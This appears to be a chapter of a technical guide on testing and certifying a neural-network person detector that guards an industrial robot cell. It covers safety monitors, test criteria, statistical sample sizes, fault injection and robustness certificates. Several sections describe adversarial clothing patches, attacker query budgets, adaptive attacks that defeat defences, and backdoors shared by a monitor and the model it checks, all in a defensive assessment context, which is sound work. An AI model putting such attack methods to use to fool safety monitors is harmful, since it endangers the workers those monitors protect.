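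Nesti and colleagues separated the neural network from its safety monitor with a hypervisor on a single circuit board. The neural network had internet access, while the monitor ran in a virtual machine without it. They exchanged data through two areas of memory, and each could write to only one. An intruder in the neural network's part of the system could then send false steering commands but could not rewrite the monitor. Two separate computers would be simpler to assess and would not depend on the hypervisor being free of faults. They would take up more space and power, but this is rarely a serious problem in a factory cell.

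Monitors can also fail without an attack. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists outdated information, wrong thresholds, interrupted services and too many alerts among the causes, and recommends that local protection keep working when a remote monitor fails. For the robot cell, this rules out a monitor that runs only in a data centre. The controller should also stop the robot whenever a regular "all clear" signal fails to arrive, instead of waiting for an alarm, because a monitor that has crashed or had its cable cut cannot send one. The signal has to change unpredictably each time, or an attacker could keep the robot running by replaying a recording of it.

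If the monitor contains a neural network, the builder has to show how independent that network is from the one it checks. The tests for shared errors and transferred attacks also apply to the monitor. For example, a monitor built from the same pretrained model as the detector may contain the same backdoor.

Even a well-protected monitor is useless if its stop command does not reach the robot. In the cause tree for the cell, the camera and scanner shared a controller and a relay. The builder can give the scanner its own relay, wired in series with the existing one, so that either relay can cut the robot's power. The scanner's signal should go directly to this new relay, without passing through any software that the camera's computer can change.

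## Writing test criteria and linking them to existing safety tests

Once the builder of the robot cell has analysed the hazards and attacks and chosen an architecture, someone has to decide what counts as passing a test. The written requirements, criteria and test procedures form the *test basis*. For a pressure switch, this can be a single line stating that the contact must open at 10 bar, plus or minus 0.2. A trained network needs a longer test basis because no single measurement shows whether it recognises people, and the builder has to work out figures that no standard provides.

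### From hazard to test record

Each line of a test basis starts with a hazard or threat from the analysis. The builder turns it into a requirement, then chooses a measurable criterion, a procedure for measuring it and a threshold for passing. The testers keep a record that lets somebody else repeat the test. The table shows these steps for a kneeling worker and the printed jacket, in a cell where both the network and the laser scanner can stop the robot.

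| Step | Unusual posture | Crafted clothing pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard or threat | The robot keeps moving while a worker kneels behind a pallet | Somebody wears a jacket that makes the network report an empty floor |
| Requirement | The network triggers the stop for a kneeling person, even if a pallet hides the legs | The cell triggers the stop whatever a person wears, even if the attacker has a copy of the network |
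| Criterion | Share of entries with no stop signal from the network within 0.3 seconds of the first image showing the head or torso | Number of patterns with which no stop signal arrives in time from either device |
| Procedure | Many different people kneel where the scanner cannot detect them, in typical clothing and lighting | A team separate from the developers computes patterns against the installed network, prints them and wears them in the cell with the arm's power off |
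| Threshold | At most 1 miss in 1,000 entries, with 95 per cent confidence | None |
| Record | Network version, settings, video, result and tester for each entry | The same, plus the pattern files, the attack method and what the attackers knew |

The threshold for kneeling comes from a short calculation. Suppose that a worker kneels in 1 of 100 entries, and that the scanner misses 1 in 1,000 of these workers because it ignores the floor around the pallet. The builder reserves a tenth of the SIL 2 limit for this hazard, or one dangerous failure in ten million hours. If *m* is the share of these hidden workers that the network also misses, then with 10 entries an hour

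10 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 × *m* ≤ 1/10,000,000

The network may therefore miss at most 1 in 1,000 of them. About 3,000 independent staged entries without a miss would be enough evidence, which is a lot of work but possible. If the network alone triggered the stop, the scanner's 1/1,000 would drop out of the formula, and the network could miss only one kneeling worker in a million. Nobody can stage three million entries, so whether the builder can test the requirement depends on the architecture.

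Comparing missed detections with a SIL limit is still only a convention, and the result depends on how often people kneel. If a new rack with low shelves raises the share of kneeling people to 1 in 10, the network is allowed to miss at most 1 in 10,000 of them. The test basis should list the assumed share and name the person who checks it.

The threshold for the jacket cannot be based on an hourly rate, because attackers choose when to attack. One successful pattern is enough for the cell to fail the test, since an attacker can wear it every day and send the file to others. If none of the 50 patterns in a test fools the cell, this shows only that one team did not succeed with the methods and time it had. The record has to describe the team's knowledge and effort so that later readers do not overestimate what the result shows.

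Testers can also miss a combination of the two lines. If they try the jackets only on people standing in the open, the scanner triggers the stop every time and the cell passes. But when someone wearing one kneels behind the pallet, the scanner cannot detect them and the network may not either. The builder would do better to remove the blind spot, by moving the pallet or adding a second scanner, than to search for a network that no pattern can fool.

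### Four questions about the test data

Clause 9.3.3 of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, gives four criteria for test data, which amount to these questions:

1. Do the data include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis?
2. Do they cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk?
3. Are there enough data for each situation, and are they diverse enough?
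4. Do the results stay stable under small changes that a person would consider irrelevant?

To answer the first question, the builder describes each hazard by attributes that a tester can search for, such as "kneeling" and "legs hidden". The tester can then easily find hazards that have no matching images.

The second question is harder because variations multiply. With 5 postures, 6 positions, 4 types of clothing, 4 lighting conditions and 3 degrees of concealment, there are 1,440 combinations. *Combinatorial testing*, an established method for ordinary software, reduces the number by requiring only that every pair of values appear together at least once. This takes at least 30 combinations and usually not many more. However, the network might fail only when a person kneels, wears dark overalls and is in dim light, and tests that cover every pair need not include all three together. For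 hazards that could kill someone, the builder should cover such triples as well.

Data can also have an unintended bias within a group. If all the kneeling workers are next to the window, a good result is little evidence of performance in the rest of the cell. TR 5469 suggests restoring the balance by collecting more images, generating some in a simulator or even removing real ones. Removing images from a test set also removes evidence, so it should be the last choice.

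Nobody can satisfy the third criterion literally, because it requires enough data to cover every possible state of the trained system, and there are far too many possible camera images. The clause's more practical advice is to derive the amount of data from the risk reduction the function must achieve and the complexity of the operating domain. The calculation for the kneeling worker does this for one situation.

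For the fourth question, testers can move an image by a few pixels or darken it slightly and check whether the network still finds the same people. This method, called *metamorphic testing*, takes little effort because testers don't have to label the altered images. They only need to know that the answer should not change. For this question, the clause also lists generating adversarial examples, checking that nobody has tampered with the data, and checking that the test images are independent of the training images.

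The jacket does not fit easily into this scheme. All four questions start from the hazard analysis, so an attack missing from that analysis will also be missing from the test data. The fourth question also concerns expected variations, which do not include a computed pattern. The threats identified by the security team should therefore be added to the list for the first question, next to the hazards.

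Somebody also has to supply the correct answer for each test image, which testers call the *oracle*. One shortcut is back-to-back testing, where a second system processes the same images and people examine only the disagreements. If both networks learned from the same data, they will probably make the same mistakes, such as classifying a kneeling worker as part of the floor, and nobody will examine those images. TR 5469 warns that such a comparison is likely to fail on the first two questions.

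A single overall score can hide the same failure. A network that finds everyone except the 20 kneeling people in a test set of 10,000 scores 99.8 per cent, so the report should give a result for every hazard.

### What carries over from IEC 61508-3

Part 3 of IEC 61508 lists techniques for developing and checking safety software. Annex A of TR 5469 comments on whether each one also works for AI. An assessor who knows IEC 61508-3 can therefore keep using its checklist and concentrate on the entries that change for AI. The table contains the most important techniques for testing, all taken from Annex A except fault injection, which comes from clause 9.4.2.

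| Technique | Assessment in TR 5469 | Use in the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| Interface testing | Applicable | Send the controller late, missing or impossible messages from the network |
| Fault injection | Extends directly to AI | Freeze the video stream, darken the image, change stored parameters |
| Black-box testing | Applicable | Show the network people and empty floors without examining its inside |
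| Probabilistic testing | Applicable, with a defined target probability and test set | Count missed entries and compare them with the permitted share |
| Traceability | Applicable | Link each hazard to its requirement, images and results |
| Limits on module size | Count parameters, connections or layers, not lines of code | Choose the smallest network that meets the requirements |
| Coding rules | Suitable for libraries, "very difficult" for models | Check the software that runs the network |
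| Structural coverage | Suitable for libraries and the code describing the model, but less informative | Check the code, without drawing conclusions about people |
| Formal proof | Possible for parts, hardly for the whole system | Prove that the controller stops when messages stop |

Interface tests and fault injection carry over most easily, because testers can judge the whole cell's reaction without knowing how the network reached its output. If the video stream freezes, the robot must stop, whatever the network outputs. A simulator lets testers combine faults that would be dangerous or impossible to create on a real machine, such as a frozen stream during a brake failure.

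The rating "applicable" leaves out some difficulties in other rows. Black-box testing often relies on *equivalence classes*, groups of inputs that a program should treat alike. In ordinary software, testers can try a few members of each class, because the rest usually go through the same branch. A network has no such branches for "standing" and "kneeling", so it may detect one kneeling worker and miss another who looks much the same. Testers can check whether a network treats the members of a class alike by answering the fourth question about test data, which concerns stability.

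Traceability is also incomplete. The builder can link the hazard "kneeling worker" to a requirement, training images and 3,000 test entries, but not to particular parameters in the network. The builder can still use these links to find requirements that have no training images and failed tests that nobody has followed up.

Structural coverage, the share of a program's code that has run during testing, is the criterion most likely to mislead. IEC 61508-3 lists targets of 100 per cent, but for many networks a single picture of an empty floor makes every line of the model's code run, so a tester could report full coverage without testing the network on any picture of a person.

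Some entries are debatable, such as Annex A's rejection of *stateless design*, in which software keeps no memory of earlier inputs, as unsuitable for AI. A network that judges each camera image separately is stateless, which makes it easier to test because earlier images cannot affect the result. The entry on certified tools is more useful because it separates training from operation. Its examples are TensorFlow, a common training tool, and TensorRT, which converts the finished model into a certified program for the machine. The conversion can alter the model's output slightly, so the final tests should use the converted version.

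Annex A states only that the row on AI for fault correction is under review, which leaves the dispute over it unsettled. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) interprets the row as advice against AI in general. It adds that the standards for nuclear plant computers and aviation software ban AI at high integrity levels, while ISO 26262 permits it by not mentioning it.

The safety distance depends on both the established tests and the new ones. According to clause 9.4.3, testers should repeat a stopping test on site several times and evaluate the results statistically, but they should test the detection of people on a large database. Suppose the arm stops within 0.5 seconds of the signal in the on-site test, and the network sends the signal within 0.3 seconds in the database test. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers almost 1.3 metres in those 0.8 seconds. Without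 the database test, the builder would count only the stopping time, calculate 0.8 metres, and put the boundary about half a metre too close to the arm.

### A trial audit with traffic signs

The German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, not to be confused with the British standards body) developed requirements and test methods for AI in vehicles in *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022), a project with the car supplier ZF. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff et al.) describes how the team arrived at 50 requirements by adapting recommendations from existing standards, mainly ISO 26262, to neural networks and adding new ones. For example, the standard's tests against worst-case errors became the requirement that performance must stay within an allowed worst-case error, whether bad weather or an attack causes the error.

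The requirements cover performance, robustness, explainability, monitoring and documentation, but not fairness or privacy. Each has a grade, from "not recommended" to "highly recommended", for every automotive integrity level. The three requirements that the paper discusses in detail are highly recommended at all four levels, so at least these three apply equally to the least and most dangerous functions.

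The team tried these three on a network that recognises German traffic signs and shows them to the driver. They chose this system mainly because it was easy to test. von Twickel (2023), in *Towards Secure AI Systems*, gives the results for a network that was more than 99 per cent accurate under normal conditions:

| Check | Pass criterion | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | Accuracy above 90% | 78.72% of 2,580 images | Failed |
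| Attack that alters pixels | Accuracy above 90% | 21.40% of 2,580 images | Failed |
| Independent data sets | No figure | Source code splits the data into three separate sets | Passed |
| Explained decisions | The sign's figures, colour or shape determine the decision | Heat maps highlight these areas | Passed |

The trial shows that an auditor can turn a general requirement into a test that a system fails. It also shows that passing a check can mean little. The heat maps suggested that the network relied on the right parts of each sign, yet the attack made it misread almost four signs in five. The evidence that the data are independent is also weak, because separate files can contain photographs of the same sign taken a moment apart.

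The 90 per cent figure is the weakest part. Von Twickel does not derive it from a hazard and applies it to both rain and attacks, although every car encounters rain and an attack happens only if someone carries it out. The figure might be strict for a display that the driver can ignore, but in the robot cell it would let one person in ten walk up to a moving arm.

A follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, was to test more complex systems from industry and prepare a technical guideline for approving vehicles. The office wanted partners with practical experience. eeNews Europe's *RD project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars* quotes one of its officials, Bargstädt-Franke, as saying that "testing standards cannot be developed on paper". *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025), which the office submitted in January 2025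 to the United Nations body that prepares vehicle regulations, probably grew out of the project. Its title suggests that the office had moved from a fixed list of requirements towards a method for deriving them, which makes sense because the main problem in the earlier trial was the lack of such a derivation.

### Criteria for attacks on AI

The European draft prEN 18282 of May 2026 covers only model flaws and attacks specific to AI. These attacks include data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. For each type of attack or flaw, the draft has measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. According to its scope, it also provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate.

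The draft may not set a pass mark. Testing takes up about 4 of its 55 pages, and the part on acceptance criteria shares a page with several other headings, so it is unlikely to contain figures for different kinds of machine. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify it in the documentation. Two providers could therefore justify very different levels of protection, although some flexibility is understandable in a fast-moving field.

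The draft's definition of an adversarial example is also too narrow. It refers to a "small perturbation" of a typical input, which covers an image with slightly altered pixels but not a jacket with a large, bright pattern. The builder should follow the scope's wider wording, which covers inputs designed to make the model err.

National bodies could comment on the draft during the summer, and DIN lists 15 July 2026 as the deadline in Germany. The draft has no track record in audits yet and does not cover ordinary IT security, which a connected robot cell also needs under the Cyber Resilience Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that different committees write the two sets of standards, without formal coordination or a published mapping between them. The builder has to work out where a signed parameter file satisfies both.

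*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds a similar lack of detail in standards on robustness. The ISO/IEC 24029 series gives an overview of methods for neural networks and describes formal methods, but a part on adversarial robustness is only planned. The European Commission's research centre wants a few requirements that apply across all sectors. No single threshold could suit both a robot cell and a program that assesses loan applications, so such general standards will probably leave builders to set their own.

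### An argument built in stages

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, focuses less on listing requirements than on the argument that connects them. Its six stages cover the safety scope, the requirements for the learned component, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. At each stage, engineers produce evidence and argue why it is sufficient. If a stage fails, they return to an earlier one. AMLAS requires the data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, which overlaps with the four questions in TR 5469.

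AMLAS assumes that training uses labelled examples. In *reinforcement learning*, a program instead tries out actions and receives rewards or penalties for the results. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the data sets with three separate plans for training, the developers' own tests and independent verification. The developers are not allowed to see the verification plan while they build the system, so they cannot tune the program to it.

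The team demonstrated the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. It had to reach its goal in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and collide with an obstacle in at most 10 per cent of missions.

| Measure | Developers' tests (1,000 missions) | General verification (500) | Start close to the obstacle (250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
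| Average time in unsafe zones | 15.94 steps | 15.51 steps | 23.48 steps |
| Collisions | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but did not meet two requirements when it started close to the obstacle. This is a good reason to add targeted tests to random ones. The team concluded that the developers should go back to the planning stage.

The example is less convincing as a model for setting thresholds. With 1,000 missions, a result of 60.2 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 57 to 63 per cent, so it does not show that the vehicle meets the 60 per cent target. The 57.6 per cent from only 250 missions does not prove a violation either. The limit of 20 time steps applies to every mission, but the team compared it with an average, and an average of 16 can include many missions above 20. The published formulas also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting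 the obstacle, so read literally they require a collision in at least 60 per cent of missions. A second person who compares each formula with its requirement would catch such a mistake.

Imrie and colleagues did not carry out the deployment stage because the vehicle had failed verification. Their example includes no attacks. They plan to repeat the work with a physical robot. They also mention an earlier project that applied three stages of AMLAS to a small physical vehicle, but only after its software was finished.

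### How the test bases compare

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes a catalogue of test criteria that the testing company TÜV Austria has developed with the Johannes Kepler University Linz since 2019. The catalogue covers secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. TÜV Austria's auditors have used it to examine several AI systems in operation and revised the criteria afterwards. They commonly found test data that had leaked into training, vague descriptions of where the system would work, neglected biases and missing checks for gradual changes in the input.

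Most of these faults are basic, and an auditor can find them without advanced tools, which suggests that even a simple test basis would improve many systems. The paper does not report how many audits were done or how often each fault occurred, and TÜV Austria sells such audits. But the list matches what the other test bases emphasise.

| Test basis | Covers | Practical trial | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
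| BSI and ZF | Failures and attacks, for AI in vehicles | One traffic sign assistant | Thresholds based on hazards |
| TÜV Austria | Software security, function, ethics and privacy, for machine learning in general | Several systems in operation | Further research on robustness, fairness and checks after certification |
| prEN 18282 | Attacks specific to AI and model flaws | None yet, as it is a draft | Ordinary failures, IT security and probably pass marks |
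| AMLAS and its extension | The safety argument for a learned component | A simulated vehicle and, in part, a small physical one | Attacks and the choice of thresholds |

None of them alone is sufficient for the robot cell. The builder could use AMLAS for the structure, TÜV Austria's approach to measure how well the network detects people, and the draft standard for a list of attacks. The 50 requirements are useful for finding gaps, provided the builder replaces their thresholds.

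### Testing the product or checking the process

These test bases differ in how much weight they give to the finished network and how much to its development. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue strongly for focusing on the finished product. They criticised the draft AI Act for requiring extensive documentation but no testable level of quality. The final Act sets no accuracy figures either.

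The argument begins with training, where a small change at the start can lead to a very different network. Even a careful process therefore does not reveal how the network will behave, and one that handles four images correctly may fail on a fifth that lies between them. The only way to find out is to measure its performance, as in a clinical trial of a drug. The provider has to define precisely the domain in which the system will work, derive the minimum performance from the risks, and test the system on random samples from that domain.

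Nessler and colleagues want testers to draw the test samples after training because they consider it a fallacy to rely on fixed test sets. Once a network's approval depends on a known set of images, information about that set will influence training, even if only through what the engineers remember. Developers of the robot cell who know that every test scene contains a wooden pallet will collect more images with wooden pallets. The network then improves on the test without getting better at detecting a worker behind a metal crate.

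In the audit, the traffic sign network passed the checks of its data and explanations but failed both performance measurements. An assessor who looked only at the documents would have approved a network that misread more than a fifth of the signs in heavy rain.

According to clause 9.3.1 of TR 5469, tests of machine learning are not always complete, so developers should also analyse and assure the development process and its inputs. In the robot cell, a random sample of 10,000 entries would contain about 100 kneeling workers, but probably none hidden from the scanner. Nessler and colleagues partly address this by allowing testers to draw more samples from critical situations if they correct the result mathematically. Testers still need the hazard analysis to identify those situations.

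Random samples are even less useful for testing resistance to attacks, because nobody in them wears the printed jacket or a backdoor's trigger. Nessler and colleagues consider protection against attacks important but secondary to statistical quality. That order is reasonable for a program that sorts photographs, but wrong for a machine that could injure someone if one attack succeeds.

The statistical test also depends on the development process, because its result is valid only if the developers knew nothing about the test images. An assessor cannot determine this from the finished network, so someone has to check who had access to the images and when. The TÜV Austria catalogue therefore starts with the statistical test and then covers the team's competence, the data collection and the monitoring.

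An assessor should therefore require both good documentation and good test results, without letting one compensate for the other. Good documents cannot make up for a network that misses kneeling workers, and a good test result is weak evidence if the developers had already seen the images. The builder can keep a fixed set of images for comparing versions during development, as long as a separate team collects new ones for the final test.

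### What the German roadmap asked for

The top recommendation in the 2022 German roadmap from DIN and DKE was a general programme for assessing and certifying trustworthy AI. The roadmap also recommended standards on data quality, and best practices and assurance methods for AI in mobility.

The work on data has gone furthest. The ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality, which TR 5469 still describes as under preparation, has since appeared. For mobility, there are the 50 requirements and the guidelines that the Federal Office submitted to the United Nations. In *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, the German testing company TÜV NORD collected test criteria for driverless regional trains from standards and similar sources and assessed a sample safety case.

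The general programme exists only as a draft. According to *A5* (2026), an article by the German security consultancy usd, the Federal Office published A5, an audit framework for trustworthy AI, in July 2026. The framework is for providers, operators and everyone else along the supply chain, and the office took comments until 31 August.

Nobody yet knows which methods suffice for which integrity level, which was the roadmap's most serious objection. IEC 61508-3 recommends techniques separately for each SIL, but the comments in Annex A of TR 5469 do not distinguish between levels. Two testing companies could therefore assess the same network for SIL 2 with different methods and thresholds, and the builder would have no recognised standard for deciding which was right.

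## Testing for chance failures and for attacks

Testers estimate how often the network in the robot cell misses people in normal use by taking a random sample of entries and counting the misses. To find out whether an attacker could make the network miss someone, they instead search for the worst input the attacker could produce, so they choose atypical inputs.

Neither result can replace the other. If none of 50 printed jackets fools the network, the statistical upper limit on the share of jackets that would fool it is about 6 per cent, but this applies only to further jackets that the same team makes in the same way. If 50 jackets do fool the network, that is no evidence about how often it misses workers in ordinary overalls.

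### How many entries without a miss

Suppose the network misses a share *p* of all entries. It detects the person in a single entry with probability 1 − *p*, and in *n* independent entries in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no misses want to rule out that a network this bad was merely lucky. For 95 per cent confidence, such luck must have a probability of at most 5 per cent:

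(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and solving for *n* gives the number of entries they need:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

Since ln(0.05) is almost −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is almost −*p* for small rates, *n* is about 3/*p*.

| Miss rate to rule out | Entries without a miss | Time in one cell with 10 entries an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 12 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 4 months |
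| 1 in 10 million | About 30 million | 340 years |

If the testers decide in advance to allow one miss, they need about 47,000 entries to support the claim of 1 in 10,000.

A network has to be much better than claimed to have a good chance of passing. One that misses exactly 1 in 10,000 people has only a 5 per cent chance of making no misses in 30,000 entries. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it can miss no more than about 1 in 285,000. A developer whose network fails may retrain it slightly and try again. If the changes make no real difference, a network with exactly the claimed miss rate has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts, so the test report should also list the failed attempts.

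### When the calculation does not hold

**The entries may not be independent.** The testers can collect their 30,000 entries by having 100 workers walk into the cell 300 times each. But if a miss depends entirely on the worker's build and clothing, they have tested only 100 independent cases, and the network could miss up to 3 per cent of other people. Consecutive images from one video are even less independent.

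**Test conditions may differ from normal use.** A summer test contains no low winter sun. If low winter sun affects 5 per cent of entries over the year and the network misses 1 person in 100 in that light, it misses at least 1 in 2,000 overall, although it may have passed the summer test at 1 in 10,000. Nessler and colleagues point out that nobody can write a formula for everything that happens in a realistic application, and suggest describing in words how someone would collect one random sample at a time. For the cell, this might mean picking a factory, a date and a minute at random and using the next entry after that minute.

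The result applies only to one version of the network with one camera and one set of thresholds. Strictly speaking, the count restarts from zero after every retraining, even if the new network is better.

Testers also have to notice every miss, so they need a record of entries that does not depend on the network, such as one from a door contact.

### The approach behind an automated car

Car makers must do the same calculation for much rarer events. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper uses the term "approval trap" for building a car first and then trying to prove its safety by driving, which would take a large fleet and many years. It proposes instead designing the car with redundant sensors,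 measuring each sensor separately and calculating the risk of the whole system. The numbers in the paper are illustrative, not BMW's own results.

In one example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Dividing misses by encounters would give the best sensor a failure probability of zero, which nobody should believe after only 1,000 trials. The framework instead uses

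estimated failure probability = (failures + 1) / (trials + 2)

This estimate is an average of all possible failure probabilities, weighted by how well each fits the data, and it assumes that every value was equally plausible beforehand. The estimates are about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per cent, though a later example in the paper prints them ten times too low. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1 in 90,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete car without looking inside would take about 100,000 successful stops, 100 times the number of tests used for each sensor.

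The saving is real, but it depends on accepting an average instead of a cautious limit and on assuming independence. Using the 95 per cent upper limits for all three sensors would make the result about six times higher. Independence can fail badly even for a camera and a laser scanner, so Werling and colleagues look for conditions that affect several parts at once. Rain, for instance, can shorten the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also lengthen the braking distance.

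They find such conditions with designed experiments. In an example with generated data, a team examines whether an obstacle's position, its angle, the car's speed and rain affect the detection distance. Changing one factor at a time takes 100 runs and reveals an effect of position and speed. Trying all 16 combinations of high and low values, six times each, takes 96 runs and also reveals an effect of the angle. The angle matters only at high speed, so the first set of runs, which varied it at low speed, could not have shown its effect. In the robot cell, dark overalls might likewise cause misses only in dim light.

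Once the team knows which factors matter, it re-enacts the dangerous situation on a test track, drawing the conditions at random from data that customers' cars have recorded.

### Simulation and rare events

The framework then combines the measurements in a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which simulates a situation many times under randomly chosen conditions. In the worked example, an obstacle partly blocks the lane. From 100,000 runs, the estimated probability of an injury above a certain severity is 5.6 in 100,000 (95 per cent interval about 4.5 to 6.7). Cars meet this situation once every 50 hours, so the rate is about one such injury per million hours, roughly ten times the permitted total. High speed contributes most to the risk in the simulation, so the engineers limit how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the next lane.

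The narrow interval accounts only for randomness in the simulation. If the braking model is wrong, another million runs will just narrow the interval around the wrong answer. The framework therefore compares some simulated cases with the behaviour of a real car.

Ordinary simulation also wastes most of its runs when the dangerous case is rare. Werling and colleagues name two remedies, importance sampling and splitting, but do not develop them. Both are easy to illustrate with the robot cell.

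With *importance sampling*, the simulator produces a dangerous case far more often than it really occurs, and the tester corrects for this afterwards. Suppose that in 1 of 100,000 entries, a worker kneels where the scanner cannot detect them. Then 100,000 ordinary runs contain about one such case, but the tester can make 50,000 of the runs kneeling cases. If the network misses 50 of these, its miss rate for hidden workers is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying this by the true frequency of kneeling cases gives one undetected hidden worker per 100 million entries. This result is only as accurate as the figure of 1 in 100,000, and the method does not cover dangerous cases that nobody thought of.

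*Splitting* divides a rare event into stages. A simulated worker might have to stay undetected for one step, then for two, and so on until they reach the arm. The simulator saves the runs that pass a stage and starts many new runs from those saved points. If there are six stages and one run in ten passes each stage, the final event has a probability of one in a million, but 1,000 runs per stage are enough to estimate it roughly.

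A simulated miss rate is useful only if the network reacts to simulated images as it does to real ones. Testers can check this by staging some of the same scenes in the cell. If the network misses 1 per cent of kneeling people in the simulator and 5 per cent in the cell, the simulator can still help to find weak points, but testers should not use it to calculate a miss rate.

### Injecting faults on purpose

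In *fault injection*, testers deliberately cause a hardware or software fault because waiting for one would take too long. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* applies this method to a neural network that estimates how full a car battery is from its voltage, current and temperature. Each input has 64 bits. The researchers fixed one bit at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle and compared the network's estimates with those from correct data. They tested 62 bits in each of the three inputs, leaving out two that could have crashed the program.

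The size of the fault did not predict the size of the error. Bits fixed at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the voltage or current data, but the temperature faults changed the estimates least. The effect of a fault also depended on the battery's charge. One voltage bit fixed at 1 had no visible effect until the charge fell below about 44 per cent, when it caused large errors that a test on a full battery alone would have missed.

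Testers of the robot cell should therefore inject each fault in several situations. A row of dead pixels at the edge of the image may matter only when a worker is kneeling in the area those pixels cover. These tests show what happens if a fault occurs. To calculate a failure rate, the engineers also need to know how often such faults occur, which they can get from hardware data.

### What an attack test has to specify

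An attack result is hard to interpret unless the testers state what the attacker knew and could do. In a *white-box* test, the attacker has a copy of the network and can calculate how each pixel affects its output. In a *black-box* test, the attacker can only submit images and observe the answers, or has no access at all and must rely on an attack built for another network working on this one too. A white-box test is the safer choice for the robot cell, since an attacker might steal or buy a copy of its network.

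The attacker's budget includes time, money, the number of attempts and the area they can cover with a pattern. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) report about 6,000 queries for each pattern. In each of 150 rounds, their program tried 20 random changes in both directions and kept what worked. The paper also describes checking every candidate under five slightly different viewing conditions. If each check took a separate query, the real number was about 30,000. Either number is small for an attacker with their own copy of the system, but an online service could notice that many similar images.

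The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Testers have to define both the attempt and the goal. An attempt could be one image or one complete walk into the cell, and the goal could be a missed detection or a robot that keeps moving. For the cell, the complete walk and the moving robot are the right choices.

They also need a control, because systems make errors without an attack. *Off the Rails* (2026) describes attacks on four systems that plan a car's path. On one recorded drive, a patch with a random pattern scored a 100 per cent "success" against one of the systems, although the collision rate did not change. The random patch revealed that the success measure was unreliable in this case. In the cell, the same people should repeat every walk in ordinary clothes and in a jacket with a random pattern.

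### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A defence that stops earlier attacks may fail once an attacker knows about it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with printed shirts and trousers in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*. Two people wore the clothes and turned in circles in front of a camera, while Faster R-CNN, a common model for detecting people, processed the images.

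One version of the detector had gone through *adversarial training*, in which developers add attacked images to the training data. Clothes designed against the unprotected detector hid the wearer from this version in only 5 per cent of images. The rate rose to 77 per cent when the team designed clothes against the protected version itself, so testing only the first set of clothes would have made the defence look far better than it was.

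The team also designed one outfit against three versions of the detector at once. It hid the wearer from the unprotected detector in 96 per cent of images, and in at least 65 per cent with each of nine defences. Two of the defences gave exactly the same results as no defence, whichever clothes the people wore. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 128 images for each result. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only two wearers, but the difference between 5 and 77 per cent is far too large to be due to chance in the sample.

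Patch size also matters. In an earlier digital test, the same team attacked a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the network. The defence helped considerably against a patch of the usual size, but gave no protection against one that was 1.5 times as long and wide and that the attacker had adapted to the defence.

Physical tests are still necessary because simulated results can be wrong in either direction. In the simulator, the defence that looks for unusually detailed parts of the image performed best of the nine against the combined outfit. With the same defence and the real clothes, the wearer escaped detection in 87.5 per cent of images, and four other defences did better.

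### What a robustness certificate covers

An attack test can show that an attack works, but it can't prove that none exists. A *robustness certificate* is a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer for a given image. One common method, *randomized smoothing*, replaces the network's single answer with a vote. A program makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to every colour value, has the network classify each copy and takes the most frequent answer. A small change to the original image shifts the noisy copies too little to change the result of the vote.

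The guaranteed distance is

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where σ is the strength of the noise, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness, and *p* is the share of copies that give the winning answer. Φ⁻¹ converts this share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For 99 per cent, this number is 2.33, so noise of 0.25 gives

*R* = 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58

To find out whether the certificate covers an attack, the tester squares the change in every colour value, adds the squares and takes the root. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels has 400 pixels with three colour values each, or 1,200 values. If the attacker changes each by 0.5, the distance is

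√(1,200 × 0.5²) = √300 ≈ 17.3

This is 30 times the guaranteed distance, so the certificate does not cover the patch. It does not even cover a change of 0.5 in all three colour values of a single pixel, which is a distance of 0.87. Faint changes across many pixels also add up, and brightening a whole image of 416 by 416 pixels by one of the usual 255 steps gives a distance of 2.8. The network may well handle such images correctly, but the certificate does not prove it.

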